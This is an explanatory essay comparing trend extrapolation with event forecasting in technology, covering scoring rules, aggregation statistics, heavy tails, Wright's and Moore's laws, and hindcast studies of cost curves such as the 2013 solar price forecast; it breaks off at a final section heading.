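# Trend Extrapolation and Event Forecasting in Technology: Which Has the Better Record

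## The two kinds of forecast and how each is scored

Organised technology forecasting began around the end of the Second World War, when the US Army Air Forces received a long survey of where military technology was heading. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines the field broadly, to include predictions of a technology's invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion. Forecasting an invention means predicting whether it will happen, while forecasting performance can mean extending a trend in yearly measurements.

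Planners use both trend extrapolation and event forecasting, as do people trying to predict the course of artificial intelligence (AI). It would help them to know which has been right more often. Comparing the two takes some care because they are scored by different rules, and the choice of rule can determine which one scores better.

A **trend forecast** predicts the future value of a measured aggregate by extending its past course. The classic example is Gordon Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Moore saw that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year, and he expected this to continue for ten more years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975. An AI example is *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. In their ForecastBench test, AI language models assign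 probabilities to future events. They found that the best models' error score was falling by about 0.016 points a year and projected that decline forward.

An **event forecast** is a prediction that a specific thing will happen, usually with a date or a probability attached. In 1963 and 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked 82 experts about the next fifty years. It used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) gives 1986 as the median date for controlled fusion power. Bastani and colleagues cite a podcast disagreement between Nate Silver and Tyler Cowen about when AI will match the best human forecasters. Silver said it would take ten to fifteen years, and Cowen said one or two.

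The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. It was ten years for Moore's forecast and 22 years for the fusion panel's.

### Whether, when, and how likely by a date

People mix up three questions about a future event: whether it will happen, when it will happen, and how probable it is by some date. The RAND survey has answers to all three. Respondents could answer "never", which was the median answer for a military force on the Moon. They gave a year for fusion, and for another major war they gave a probability, with a median of 10 percent within ten years.

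A "when" answer is often a probability forecast reduced to a single year. Gordon and Helmer asked each expert on scientific breakthroughs to spread a probability over several time intervals, then took the year by which the cumulative probability reached 50 percent. This discards most of the expert's answer. Someone whose 50 percent year for fusion was 1986 might have thought it 55 percent likely by 2000, or 95 percent likely. The survey's quartiles for fusion, 1980 and 2000, don't show which, because they measure disagreement among the experts rather than each expert's uncertainty.

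### Exponential trends and doubling time

Moore's observation became known as Moore's law, though it is a regularity in what engineers and companies achieved, not a law of nature. It also shows how to read most of the trends that technology forecasters use. On ordinary graph paper, a quantity that gains the same amount every year makes a straight line, while one that doubles every year makes a curve that looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor, the doubling quantity makes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Moore drew his 1965 graph this way, with one doubling per step. He had just five data points, according to EEJournal.

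The doubling time is the number of years between any two readings divided by the number of doublings between them. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives 2,308 transistors for the average microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. That is an increase of about 25 million times, or 24.6 doublings in 50 years, so the doubling time is 2.03 years.

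Moore first forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years, and he was right. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) then broke that growth into its sources to see whether it could continue. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 since 1959, and finer lines a factor of about 32. He attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to cleverer circuit design, which he thought could contribute only another factor of four. He therefore expected the rate to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. A lasting change in a trend's rate or direction is called a structural break. The fifty-year success that people credit to Moore belongs to the revised rate, since annual doubling from 1971 to 2021 would have multiplied the count by about a million billion.

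### Scoring a quantity or a date

Forecasts of a quantity can be scored by percentage error, which is the gap between forecast and outcome divided by the outcome. This measure is lopsided because a price forecast can be at most 100 percent too low but can be 900 percent too high. Logarithmic error suits exponential trends better. The base-2 logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome measures the error in doublings, so a forecast of twice the true value scores +1 and a forecast of half scores −1.

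Some forecasters give a range instead of a single value, or a distributional forecast, which assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes. The simplest check is interval coverage, the share of ranges that contain the outcome. For 90 percent intervals, that share should be about 90 percent. Coverage doesn't show whether the ranges were narrow enough to be useful, so interval scores also penalize width. The AI forecasting study *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses an interval score for its numeric questions and divides it by the size of the outcome to make questions in different units comparable.

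The score for a date forecast is its error in years, though some studies count a forecast as correct if it misses by no more than 30 percent of its horizon. Unlike with a quantity, the final error is unknown until the event occurs. No fusion plant yet supplies a grid, so RAND's median forecast date of 1986 is already forty years too early, and the error is still growing.

### Scoring a probability

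The standard score for probabilities comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its modern form the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a person who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25. Suppose a forecaster puts probabilities on four product launches:

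| Launch | Stated probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| C | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |
| D | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |

Her Brier score is 0.50 divided by 4, or 0.125. Launch D accounts for most of it. If she had put Launch D at 95 percent, that one miss would have added 0.90 to the total and raised her average to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

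Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70 percent likely. If she reports 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she rounds up to certainty, it is 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the unsquared gap lacks this property. By that measure, her expected score would be 0.42 if she reported 0.7 and only 0.30 if she reported certainty.

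Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About 70 percent of the events a forecaster calls 70 percent likely should happen. Brier checked a series of 85 rain forecasts and found the forecasters overconfident. When they put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained about half the time. Calibration needs its own check because a decent Brier score can hide problems with it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) notes that an overconfident forecaster can still score well by being good at telling the events that happen from those that don't. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow.

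### One forecast, three verdicts

All the figures in this example are invented. Solar modules cost $2.00 per watt in January 2010, and a forecaster predicts a price of $0.50 for January 2020. Her forecast can be scored as a price, as a date (the price reaches $0.50 in January 2020), or as a yes/no event (the price is at or below $0.50 by January 2020), to which she assigns a 90 percent probability. The table shows its scores under two possible outcomes, assuming in each case that the price falls by the same percentage every year.

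| Scored as | Price in 2020 is $0.25 | Price in 2020 is $0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 100 percent too high, a full doubling | 4 percent too low |
| Date | Price reaches $0.50 3.3 years before her date | About 0.3 years after her date |
| Yes/no event | Happened: Brier score 0.01 | Did not happen: Brier score 0.81 |

If the price drops to $0.25, her price forecast is off by a factor of two, but her event forecast scores almost perfectly. If the price stops at $0.52, her price forecast is nearly exact, but her event forecast scores very badly. In either case, someone could make her look good or bad by choosing which score to report.

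For the date row, the error in years is the error in doublings multiplied by the doubling time, so the same error in level produces a larger error in date when the trend is slower. Under Moore's law, misjudging the level by a factor of two puts the date off by two years. For something that grows 3 percent a year, the same mistake puts it off by 23 years.

Real forecasts have met this fate. RAND's population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the panel was about a sixth too low. For 2100 it arrived at something like 8 billion. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short RAND look back, observed that the world already had 7.8 billion people and called the calculations off by about 80 years. A sixth sounds forgivable and eighty years sounds ridiculous, yet both errors come from the same underestimate of population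 growth. (In fairness to the panel, Gordon and Helmer had offered the 2100 figures only as what thoughtful people found conceivable, and had expressly declined to call them predictions.)

If one study reports that most trend forecasts landed within 20 percent of the actual value, and another reports that a third of event forecasts came true, the two results have no common unit. The two tests can also rank the same forecasters differently. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which has AI models forecast developments in a simulated world, some models rank well on yes/no questions but lower on quantities.

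The surviving records also differ in quality. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old forecasts of ten years or more and was mostly frustrated. Many were too vague to judge, and most had no stated confidence, so they cannot be given a Brier score. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but RAND's forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to judge because nobody specified how accurate a "reliable" forecast had to be. Trend forecasts usually avoid this problem because they come with a unit. Event forecasts have to be worded well to be scored, and discarding the unclear ones leaves an unrepresentative sample.

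Counting hits and misses also makes event forecasters look more accurate than they were, because the count leaves out important events they did not predict. Gordon and Helmer conceded that their survey could not hope to uncover unanticipated breakthroughs. A trend forecast's error, by contrast, includes the effect of any surprise that moves the aggregate being forecast.

### Baselines and easy questions

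A forecaster can earn a good Brier score with no insight into any of the events if those events are rare. If only 2 percent of them happen, assigning 2 percent to each one scores about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for assigning 50 percent to each. Lists of speculative technologies with short deadlines allow this. Muehlhauser gives other easy ways to look good, such as predicting that world population will exceed 5 billion in ten years, or achieving excellent calibration by giving 50 percent to each toss of a fair coin.

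A forecast shows skill only if it beats a baseline, which is a simple rule for forecasting. Brier's baseline was the frequency of rain. In his worked example it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the forecasts scored 0.095 on the modern scale, where scores are half of Brier's because he counted "rain" and "no rain" separately. Forecasting 30 percent each time would have scored a worse 0.21. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, describes a skill score as the gain over a reference forecast divided by the gain a perfect forecast would make. In Brier's example that is (0.21 − 0.095) / 0.21, or about 55 percent.

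Trend forecasts are usually compared with two baselines, "no change" and "same growth as before". A forecaster who only extends the trend line cannot show skill against the second baseline, because his forecast is the same as the baseline, but it may still be the best forecast available. It is hard to find a baseline nearly as good for a one-off breakthrough, such as the first fusion plant, because it has no past frequency.

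Forecasters also choose which questions to answer. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) points out that the standard scoring rules ignore this choice. ForecastBench corrects for it by estimating how hard each question was and adjusting the Brier score, so a good result on an easy question earns less credit. This method needs many forecasters answering overlapping sets of questions, and the long-range forecasts of past decades rarely meet that condition.

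### Cases in between

Some forecasts belong to both kinds because the event is simply a trend crossing a threshold. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* gives the example of whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6 percent. The answer is yes or no, but the only difficult part is forecasting the growth figure.

Bastani and colleagues used their trend to forecast an event of this sort. They extended the models' falling error score until it met that of superforecasters, people picked for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The lines met in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems had probably reached parity by July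 2026. That is about four months early and well inside the interval, and it favours Cowen's guess over Silver's. However, the human scores date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical method to link scores from different sets of questions. The projected date also depended on the choice of scale. An update before the July result had put parity in March 2027, but the date moved to May when Kučinskas and colleagues switched to an index based on the square root of the Brier score. The date moved even though the forecasts had not changed, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

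A count of events mixes the two kinds of forecast in the opposite way. A single riot is an event that is hard to predict, but the number of riots in the Philippines over thirty days, which is a question in ForecastBench, is an aggregate that a forecaster can extrapolate from past counts. The forecaster may get the count nearly right without being able to name the town where the next riot will break out.

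## Why totals should be easier to predict than single events

A month's riot count is easier to forecast than the next riot, and the same is true of inventions for the same reason. If independent advances arrive in a field at an average rate of 10 a year, the expected total for a decade is 100. We can divide the decade into slices so short that each has a tiny probability *p* of containing an advance. A yes/no outcome with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is almost exactly *p* when *p* is tiny. The variances of independent slices add, so the variance of the decade's total equals its expected value, 100, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 10. About two decades in three should therefore bring between 90 and 110 advances. Statisticians call this pattern of counts a Poisson distribution.

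If a particular advance has a rate of 0.1 a year, the mean wait for it is 1/0.1, or 10 years, and the chance that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is e^(−0.1*t*). That chance is 95 percent at about six months and 5 percent at about 30 years, so the 90 percent range for the wait runs between those two times. A hundred such candidates, with new ones replacing those that arrive, would produce the field's 10 advances a year. Someone who knew the rates perfectly could forecast the total to within about 10 percent but could say almost nothing about when any one advance would arrive.

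Mathematical conjectures provide a rough check. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal estimated what share of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia remained open at each age. The curve was close to exponential, with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, a single conjecture has a 90 percent chance of being resolved between about 9 and 500 years after it is posed, while about three conjectures in a pool of 500 open ones should be resolved each year. Bergal warns that the conjectures people remember may not be typical.

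The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but the rate rose in 2026. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to one model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these covered 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems rank as most important. At Bergal's rate, OpenAI published about thirty years' worth of results in one day. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that by early December AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis.

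Knowing that the model was good at mathematics would not have been enough to forecast the October total. The 45 percent success rate that OpenAI had announced earlier would have predicted 1,800 results from 4,000 problems, which is almost five times too high. Chance alone would move the total by only about 30 either way.

### Averages and shared shocks

Many trends are averages of separate contributions. Suppose there are *N* of them, each with standard deviation *s*, and each pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their sum has *N* terms of *s*² and *N*(*N* − 1) cross terms of *rs*². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the mean:

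Variance of the mean = s² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

If the contributions are independent, *r* is zero and the variance of the mean shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. With any positive correlation it can't fall below *rs*², because a shock that hits every contribution at once doesn't cancel out. The table gives the standard deviation of the mean as a percentage of *s*.

| Contributions | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
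|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 32 | 44 | 74 |
| 100 | 10 | 33 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 32 | 71 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a hundred contributions worth only about nine independent ones.

New drug approvals show how much a shared change can matter. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 1,222 new drugs from 1950 to 2008, or about 21 a year. At that rate, a decade would bring 207, give or take 14. But the yearly counts in the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) add up to about 465 for 2016 to 2025. Those counts were only somewhat more scattered than a Poisson process would produce, with a standard deviation of about 10 instead of 7, and nearly all of the excess comes from 2016, which had just 22 approvals. So approvals behaved much like independent events arriving at a steady rate, but that rate was more than twice the 1950 to 2008 average.

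Silverberg's review of the evidence in *Long Waves* (2003) reports that major innovations bunch together more than a Poisson process allows, even after allowing for a rising trend, while patent counts are relatively smooth. The bunching has no regular period, so it doesn't help forecast the next cluster. In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen found support only for the weakest kind of clustering, in which the counts vary more than their mean would imply. This still widens the forecast. If the rate of 10 advances a year is itself uncertain by 30 percent, the variance of the decade's total rises from 100 to 1,000, and "give or take 10" becomes "give or take 32".

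A smooth trend doesn't prove that many small contributions are averaging out. AI developers track algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, credited the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with about 20 percent of the gains, or nearly two years of progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found the gains much more concentrated. They removed innovations from small models, measured how much more computing the models then needed, and compared how old and new designs improved with scale. When they extrapolated to 2023, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together made up 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct,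 measured on a logarithmic scale.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that steady growth in spending turned two changes into a steady efficiency trend. Both changes save more computing in larger training runs, and the computing used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. The researchers extrapolate far beyond their experiments, in which the largest models had only 29 million parameters. But if they are right, someone who extends the efficiency trend is mostly assuming that computing budgets will keep growing, and a halt in spending would disrupt the whole trend at once.

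### Many routes to the same result

An aggregate can also improve even if any one way of improving it fails. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder et al., 2025) cites an industry benchmark of 10 percent for the share of drugs that succeed after entering clinical trials. If ten drugs for the same disease enter trials and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. With thirty drugs, it is 96 percent. A forecast that a particular drug will succeed still has a 10 percent chance of being right, however many others are in trials.

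Moore's law could still hold when engineers ran out of ways to design cleverer circuits, because they could also make chips larger and lines finer. A forecast that a particular kind of transistor would take over the industry could not come true through progress on a different kind.

Independence matters here too. If all thirty drugs act on the same protein and that protein turns out to have nothing to do with the disease, they will all fail. The aggregate also has to measure the need itself, such as the cost of storing a gigabyte, rather than one way of meeting it, such as the cost of a hard drive. The cost of storing a gigabyte can keep falling after hard drives stop improving if another technology replaces them.

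### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some trends hold partly because people plan around them. A new generation of chips needs machines, materials and design software from different companies, all ready at about the same time. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry published roadmaps that extended the trend and gave each supplier a date to aim for. A firm that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had good reason to spend what it took to keep up. Moore's law is therefore weaker evidence for trends that nobody uses as a plan. (Companies also work to meet the launch dates they announce, so some event forecasts get the same help.)

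People can also act to make a forecast fail. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, cite Anthony Fauci's warning in June 2020 that COVID-19 infections could reach 100,000 a day. They argue that nobody should score the warning for accuracy, because its purpose was to show what could happen if people didn't act. People's responses to forecasts therefore tend to improve the accuracy of forecasts about things they want, such as cheaper chips, and reduce it for things they want to prevent.

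### When one event makes up most of the total

The argument so far depends on no single contribution dominating the total. This condition fails for some quantities, which is the most serious objection to the theory. A quantity has a heavy tail, or fat tail, if the chance of exceeding a large value *x* falls only as a power of *x*, roughly as *x*^(−α). The smaller the tail parameter α, the more the extremes dominate.

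According to Taleb and colleagues, a heavy-tailed distribution with an α of 1 or less has no theoretical mean, so the average of past data doesn't converge as more data is added. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and the *s*² in the averaging formula has no finite value. As a rule of thumb, they treat anything with an α up to 2.5 as impossible to forecast in practice. When α is about 1.13, 20 percent of cases make up 80 percent of the total, and the average of 10¹⁴ observations is only about as reliable as the average of 30 from a normal distribution. They estimate that α for pandemic deaths is below 1. Cirillo's section of the review *Forecasting* (2020) repeats these thresholds and lists earthquakes, floods, financial markets and wars as other heavy-tailed phenomena.

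A century's pandemic deaths may come mostly from one pandemic, so nobody can forecast the total without forecasting that event. A yes/no question, such as whether any pandemic will kill more than ten million people, is easier here. A forecaster can estimate that probability fairly well even when estimating the expected death toll is hopeless. Taleb and colleagues accept this but think it is of little use, because a small error in the probability of a disaster can mean a huge error in the expected damage.

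They also argue that when a quantity grows exponentially, a modest error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the level, which bears directly on technology trends. If the annual rate is off by 0.05 on a logarithmic scale, the forecast is wrong by a factor of 2.7 after twenty years. Uncertainty about the rate can therefore give the level a heavy tail even when the rate has none.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested cost forecasts for manufactured products by running hindcasts on 53 technologies, applying their method to data up to a past date and comparing the result with what followed. They forecast the median of the logarithm of cost, not the mean, and found little evidence of heavy tails in the errors. They also concluded that long-term trends were consistent enough to forecast without knowing anything about the particular technology.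 Their errors grew with the forecast horizon as random shocks accumulated.

That result doesn't apply to every aggregate in technology. Each approval adds one to the number of new drugs, so no single drug can dominate that total. But in a piece for the OECD, Scannell notes that most new drugs bring in little revenue and warns that averages and trends from such skewed data can mislead. A forecaster could predict the number of approvals correctly and still miss most of the revenue by failing to foresee one very successful drug.

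### Ceilings and forgotten trends

No quantity can double forever. Growth towards a ceiling often follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which starts out almost exactly exponential, then bends and levels off. The early data therefore give little warning of the ceiling. Someone who extends the early exponential will be only 11 percent too high when the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, but too high by a factor of 2 at half the ceiling and by a factor of 10 at nine tenths. Going from a tenth to a half takes just over three of the original doubling times, or about six years for something that doubles every two years.

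A total can keep rising after one technology reaches its ceiling, but only if another arrives in time to take over. Silverberg describes research in which successive technologies fill the same need, each along its own logistic curve. For transport and energy systems, each curve often takes about fifty years, and the curves are also spaced about fifty years apart. The arrival of the next technology is an event, and anyone who extends a trend past the current technology's ceiling is assuming that it will happen.

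People who trust trends may also be looking only at the ones that lasted. Suppose each of 1,000 trends has an even chance of keeping its rate through any given decade. About 31 will last fifty years by luck alone, and those are the ones people will call laws. Plenty of past trends have broken, but they are less famous.

Farmer and Lafond's data have some of this problem. They chose their series mainly by availability, starting with 66 technologies and then dropping 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They judged this from each technology's full history, which a forecaster partway through it would not have had. Removing various parts of the data didn't change their basic results. This is good evidence that a few odd series didn't drive the findings, but it can't show how series that nobody collected would have affected them.

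### Events that are easy to forecast

Some single events are easy to predict because the uncertain steps are already over. A drug entering clinical trials has about a 10 percent chance of success. By the time the FDA reviews it, the odds are far better. In 2025 the agency approved 46 novel drugs and turned down 18, at least for the time being. The timing is even easier to predict, since the FDA met its target date for 44 of those 46 approvals. It is also easy to predict that a half-built factory will be finished or that a satellite with a paid launch will go up, although such projects often run late. Money and a timetable help much less when a hard technical problem remains, as decades of work on fusion power show.

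An event forecast is also easy when a steady trend is about to cross a threshold and the result isn't likely to be close. A forecast that comes true if any one of many events happens is even easier. In the field that averages 10 independent advances a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The forecast "There will be an advance next year" is therefore nearly certain to come true, as long as it doesn't have to name the advance.

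## Tests of cost and performance curves on past data

In theory, forecasts of totals should be more accurate than forecasts of single events, at least when no single event dominates the total. Researchers have tested how accurate trend forecasts are in practice by running hindcasts on dozens of products with yearly cost records. Costs suit this test because errors in the prices of milk and memory chips can both be expressed as a ratio of forecast to outcome.

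### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, noticed that each doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the labour needed per aircraft by the same fraction. Researchers have since found the pattern in the costs of many other products and call it Wright's law, or the experience curve. If *x* is cumulative production, meaning every unit made so far, then

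Cost per unit = B × x^(−w)

where *B* and *w* are constants for that product. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If *w* is 0.32, the cost falls by 20 percent per doubling, and forecasters call that percentage the learning rate.

The usual explanation is that people get better at making things with practice. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) links the shape of the curve to the variety of problems that come up. Factory workers soon learn to handle the common problems, but if there are many different rare ones, each further improvement takes much more experience than the last. Engineers who plan the training of large language models use the same kind of curve, but they measure experience in units of text instead of aircraft built.

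Under Moore's law, in the broad sense that these researchers use, cost falls by a steady percentage every year, however much anyone produces. Wright's law instead ties cost to cumulative production, but the two laws often fit the same data equally well. If cost falls at a rate *m* a year and cumulative production grows at a rate *g*, Wright's law holds automatically, with *w* = *m*/*g*. Around 2010, for example, the production of solar modules was doubling about every three years, and their price had long been falling by about 10 percent a year, or 26 percent per doubling.

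Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If solar production began to double every two years, Wright's law would predict a 14 percent annual fall in prices, while Moore's law would still predict 10 percent. A government that subsidises a technology to make it cheaper is relying on Wright's law, but a good fit to past data doesn't show that increasing production lowers costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) points out that cause and effect can run the other way, because a lower price leads people to buy more. One objection in *A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power* is that costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to output.

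### Six formulas and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared these two laws with four other formulas, using 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies. For every technology and every possible starting year, they fitted each formula to the earlier data, forecast the later costs and recorded the logarithmic error.

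| Formula | What the cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall, by a small margin |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close to Wright, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | This year's production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's production and earlier cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
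| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

The Nordhaus formula fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final ranking. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so many different weightings of the two fit past data about equally well but give different forecasts. The simplest formulas did best partly because they had fewer parameters to estimate.

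Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors grew steadily with the horizon. The square root of the logarithmic error started at about 0.17 and rose by about 0.025 for each year ahead, which implies a typical error of around 10 percent after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of 2.8 after twenty.

The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of formula. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast because their costs barely changed. Farmer and Lafond later found that technologies that improve faster tend to have more erratic costs. This makes fast-improving technologies, whose trends people most want to extend, among the hardest to forecast accurately.

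Lafond and colleagues explain why Wright's law and Moore's law performed so similarly. They worked out the expected forecast error for Wright's law and tested it on 51 technologies. When production grows at a constant rate, the two laws have the same expected error. Wright's law can do better only if production growth varies enough to show how costs respond to it, and most of the production histories were smooth.

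Their hindcasts also gave Wright's law the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. For example, *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) projects that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040, but this central forecast depends on the assumption that the payload sent to orbit keeps growing by 13.3 percent a year, the average since 2010. For an ordinary forecast of a cost in a given year, when no policy change is being considered, Moore's law is simpler and about as good.

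### How wrong a trend forecast should be

Farmer and Lafond asked a different question: whether a forecaster can know in advance how large the error is likely to be. They worked with the natural logarithm of the cost, which changes each year by a steady amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + shock

This is a random walk with drift, in which the shocks have a standard deviation of *K*. For solar modules the drift was −0.10 and *K* was 0.15, so a typical year's shock was larger than a typical year's progress, and an observer could have learned very little about the trend from two or three years of prices.

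Farmer and Lafond treat prices as a random walk, in which shocks are permanent, so they forecast by starting from the latest price and applying the average yearly change. Someone who fits a straight line through past data instead expects a price that has jumped above the line to return to it. Farmer and Lafond found that their method gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

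Suppose the forecaster averages the past *m* yearly changes and looks *t* years ahead. The error has two sources:

- Each future shock adds *K*² to the variance, so *t* years of shocks add *K*²*t*.
- The forecaster has only an estimate of the drift. An average of *m* changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies any error in the drift by *t*, which multiplies its variance by *t*², giving *K*²*t*²/*m*.

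Together these give

Variance of the error = K² × (t + t²/m)

Future shocks matter more than the error in the drift when the forecast horizon is shorter than the record of past changes. The reverse is true at longer horizons.

If a product costs $1.00 today and has a drift of −0.10, a *K* of 0.15 and 20 past changes to learn from, the median forecast for ten years ahead is e^(−1), or 37 cents. The variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/20), or about 0.34, and the standard deviation is 0.58. Since e^0.58 is about 1.8, the 68 percent range is 37/1.8 to 37 × 1.8, or 21 to 66 cents.

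Farmer and Lafond then tested the formula on their 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast used only five past changes, so that even short records would yield many tests. They divided each error by the technology's estimated *K* so that they could pool errors from products as different as milk and transistors.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Shocks tended to come in runs, with a bad year often following another bad year, a pattern that statisticians call autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond allowed for it by making each year's shock a fresh one plus a fraction θ of the previous year's. The term (t + t²/m) in the formula then becomes

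[(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (t + t²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

They set θ at 0.63. In the example, this leaves the median alone and widens the range:

| | Without the correction | With θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| Median after ten years | 37 cents | 37 cents |
| 68 percent range | 21 to 66 cents | 17 to 80 cents |
| Chance that the cost is no lower than today | 4 percent | 10 percent |

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the real ones, so the match in overall size is little evidence for the correction. When they averaged estimates of θ from the individual technologies, they got only about 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low. But 0.63 did reasonably well at fitting the errors at twenty different horizons and at reproducing how often large errors occurred, and a single adjustable number could easily have failed to do either.

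The 6,391 forecasts also overlap heavily, so the same run of bad years can spoil dozens of them. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated many datasets with the same lengths and overlaps as the real one. The real errors fell within the simulated range.

Increasing the number of past changes used in the forecasts from 4 to 16 reduced the errors about as much as it would have if each technology's drift were constant. Structural breaks occurred, but not often enough to make older data misleading. Beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall somewhat less than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this.

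### The solar forecast of 2013

Farmer and Lafond used the method to forecast the price of solar modules, which had fallen from $256 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. Adjusted for inflation, the price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330. They expected it to keep falling by about 10 percent a year and estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

For 2024, their formula gives a median of 27 cents per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95 percent range from 6 cents to $1.28. Chinese factories sold standard modules that year for around 10 cents per watt, or about 7.5 cents in 2013 dollars. The formula correctly predicted that the price would fall, and the actual price was just inside the range. But the median was 3.6 times the actual price, and on the median path the price would not have reached 7.5 cents until about 2037.

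This comparison somewhat overstates the forecast's error, because the Chinese price reflects a glut and excludes tariffs. The average price that buyers paid worldwide was closer to the median, but still below it. Other forecasters did no better at anticipating the fall. pv magazine describes a comparison of 40 studies and 150 scenarios in which a few studies tracked the decline in large-scale solar prices from 2020 to 2022, but none predicted the plunge.

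The width of the range matters as much as the miss. The range would have given limited help to a buyer deciding in 2013 whether to plan for modules at 6 cents or at $1.28. Still, it accurately reflected what 33 yearly changes in a volatile price could show, and a narrower range might well have missed the outcome.

Farmer and Lafond also used their trend to forecast an event, the date when solar would become cheaper than a hypothetical rival technology. That date was uncertain by many years, even with a good trend and a precise threshold. The rival cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and was not getting cheaper on average. On the median path, solar becomes cheaper after 11 years, in 2024. If the rival's price stays exactly flat, their formula gives solar about a 10 percent chance of being cheaper in 2018, 50 percent in 2024 and 72 percent in 2030.

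### Cost curves against expert judgment

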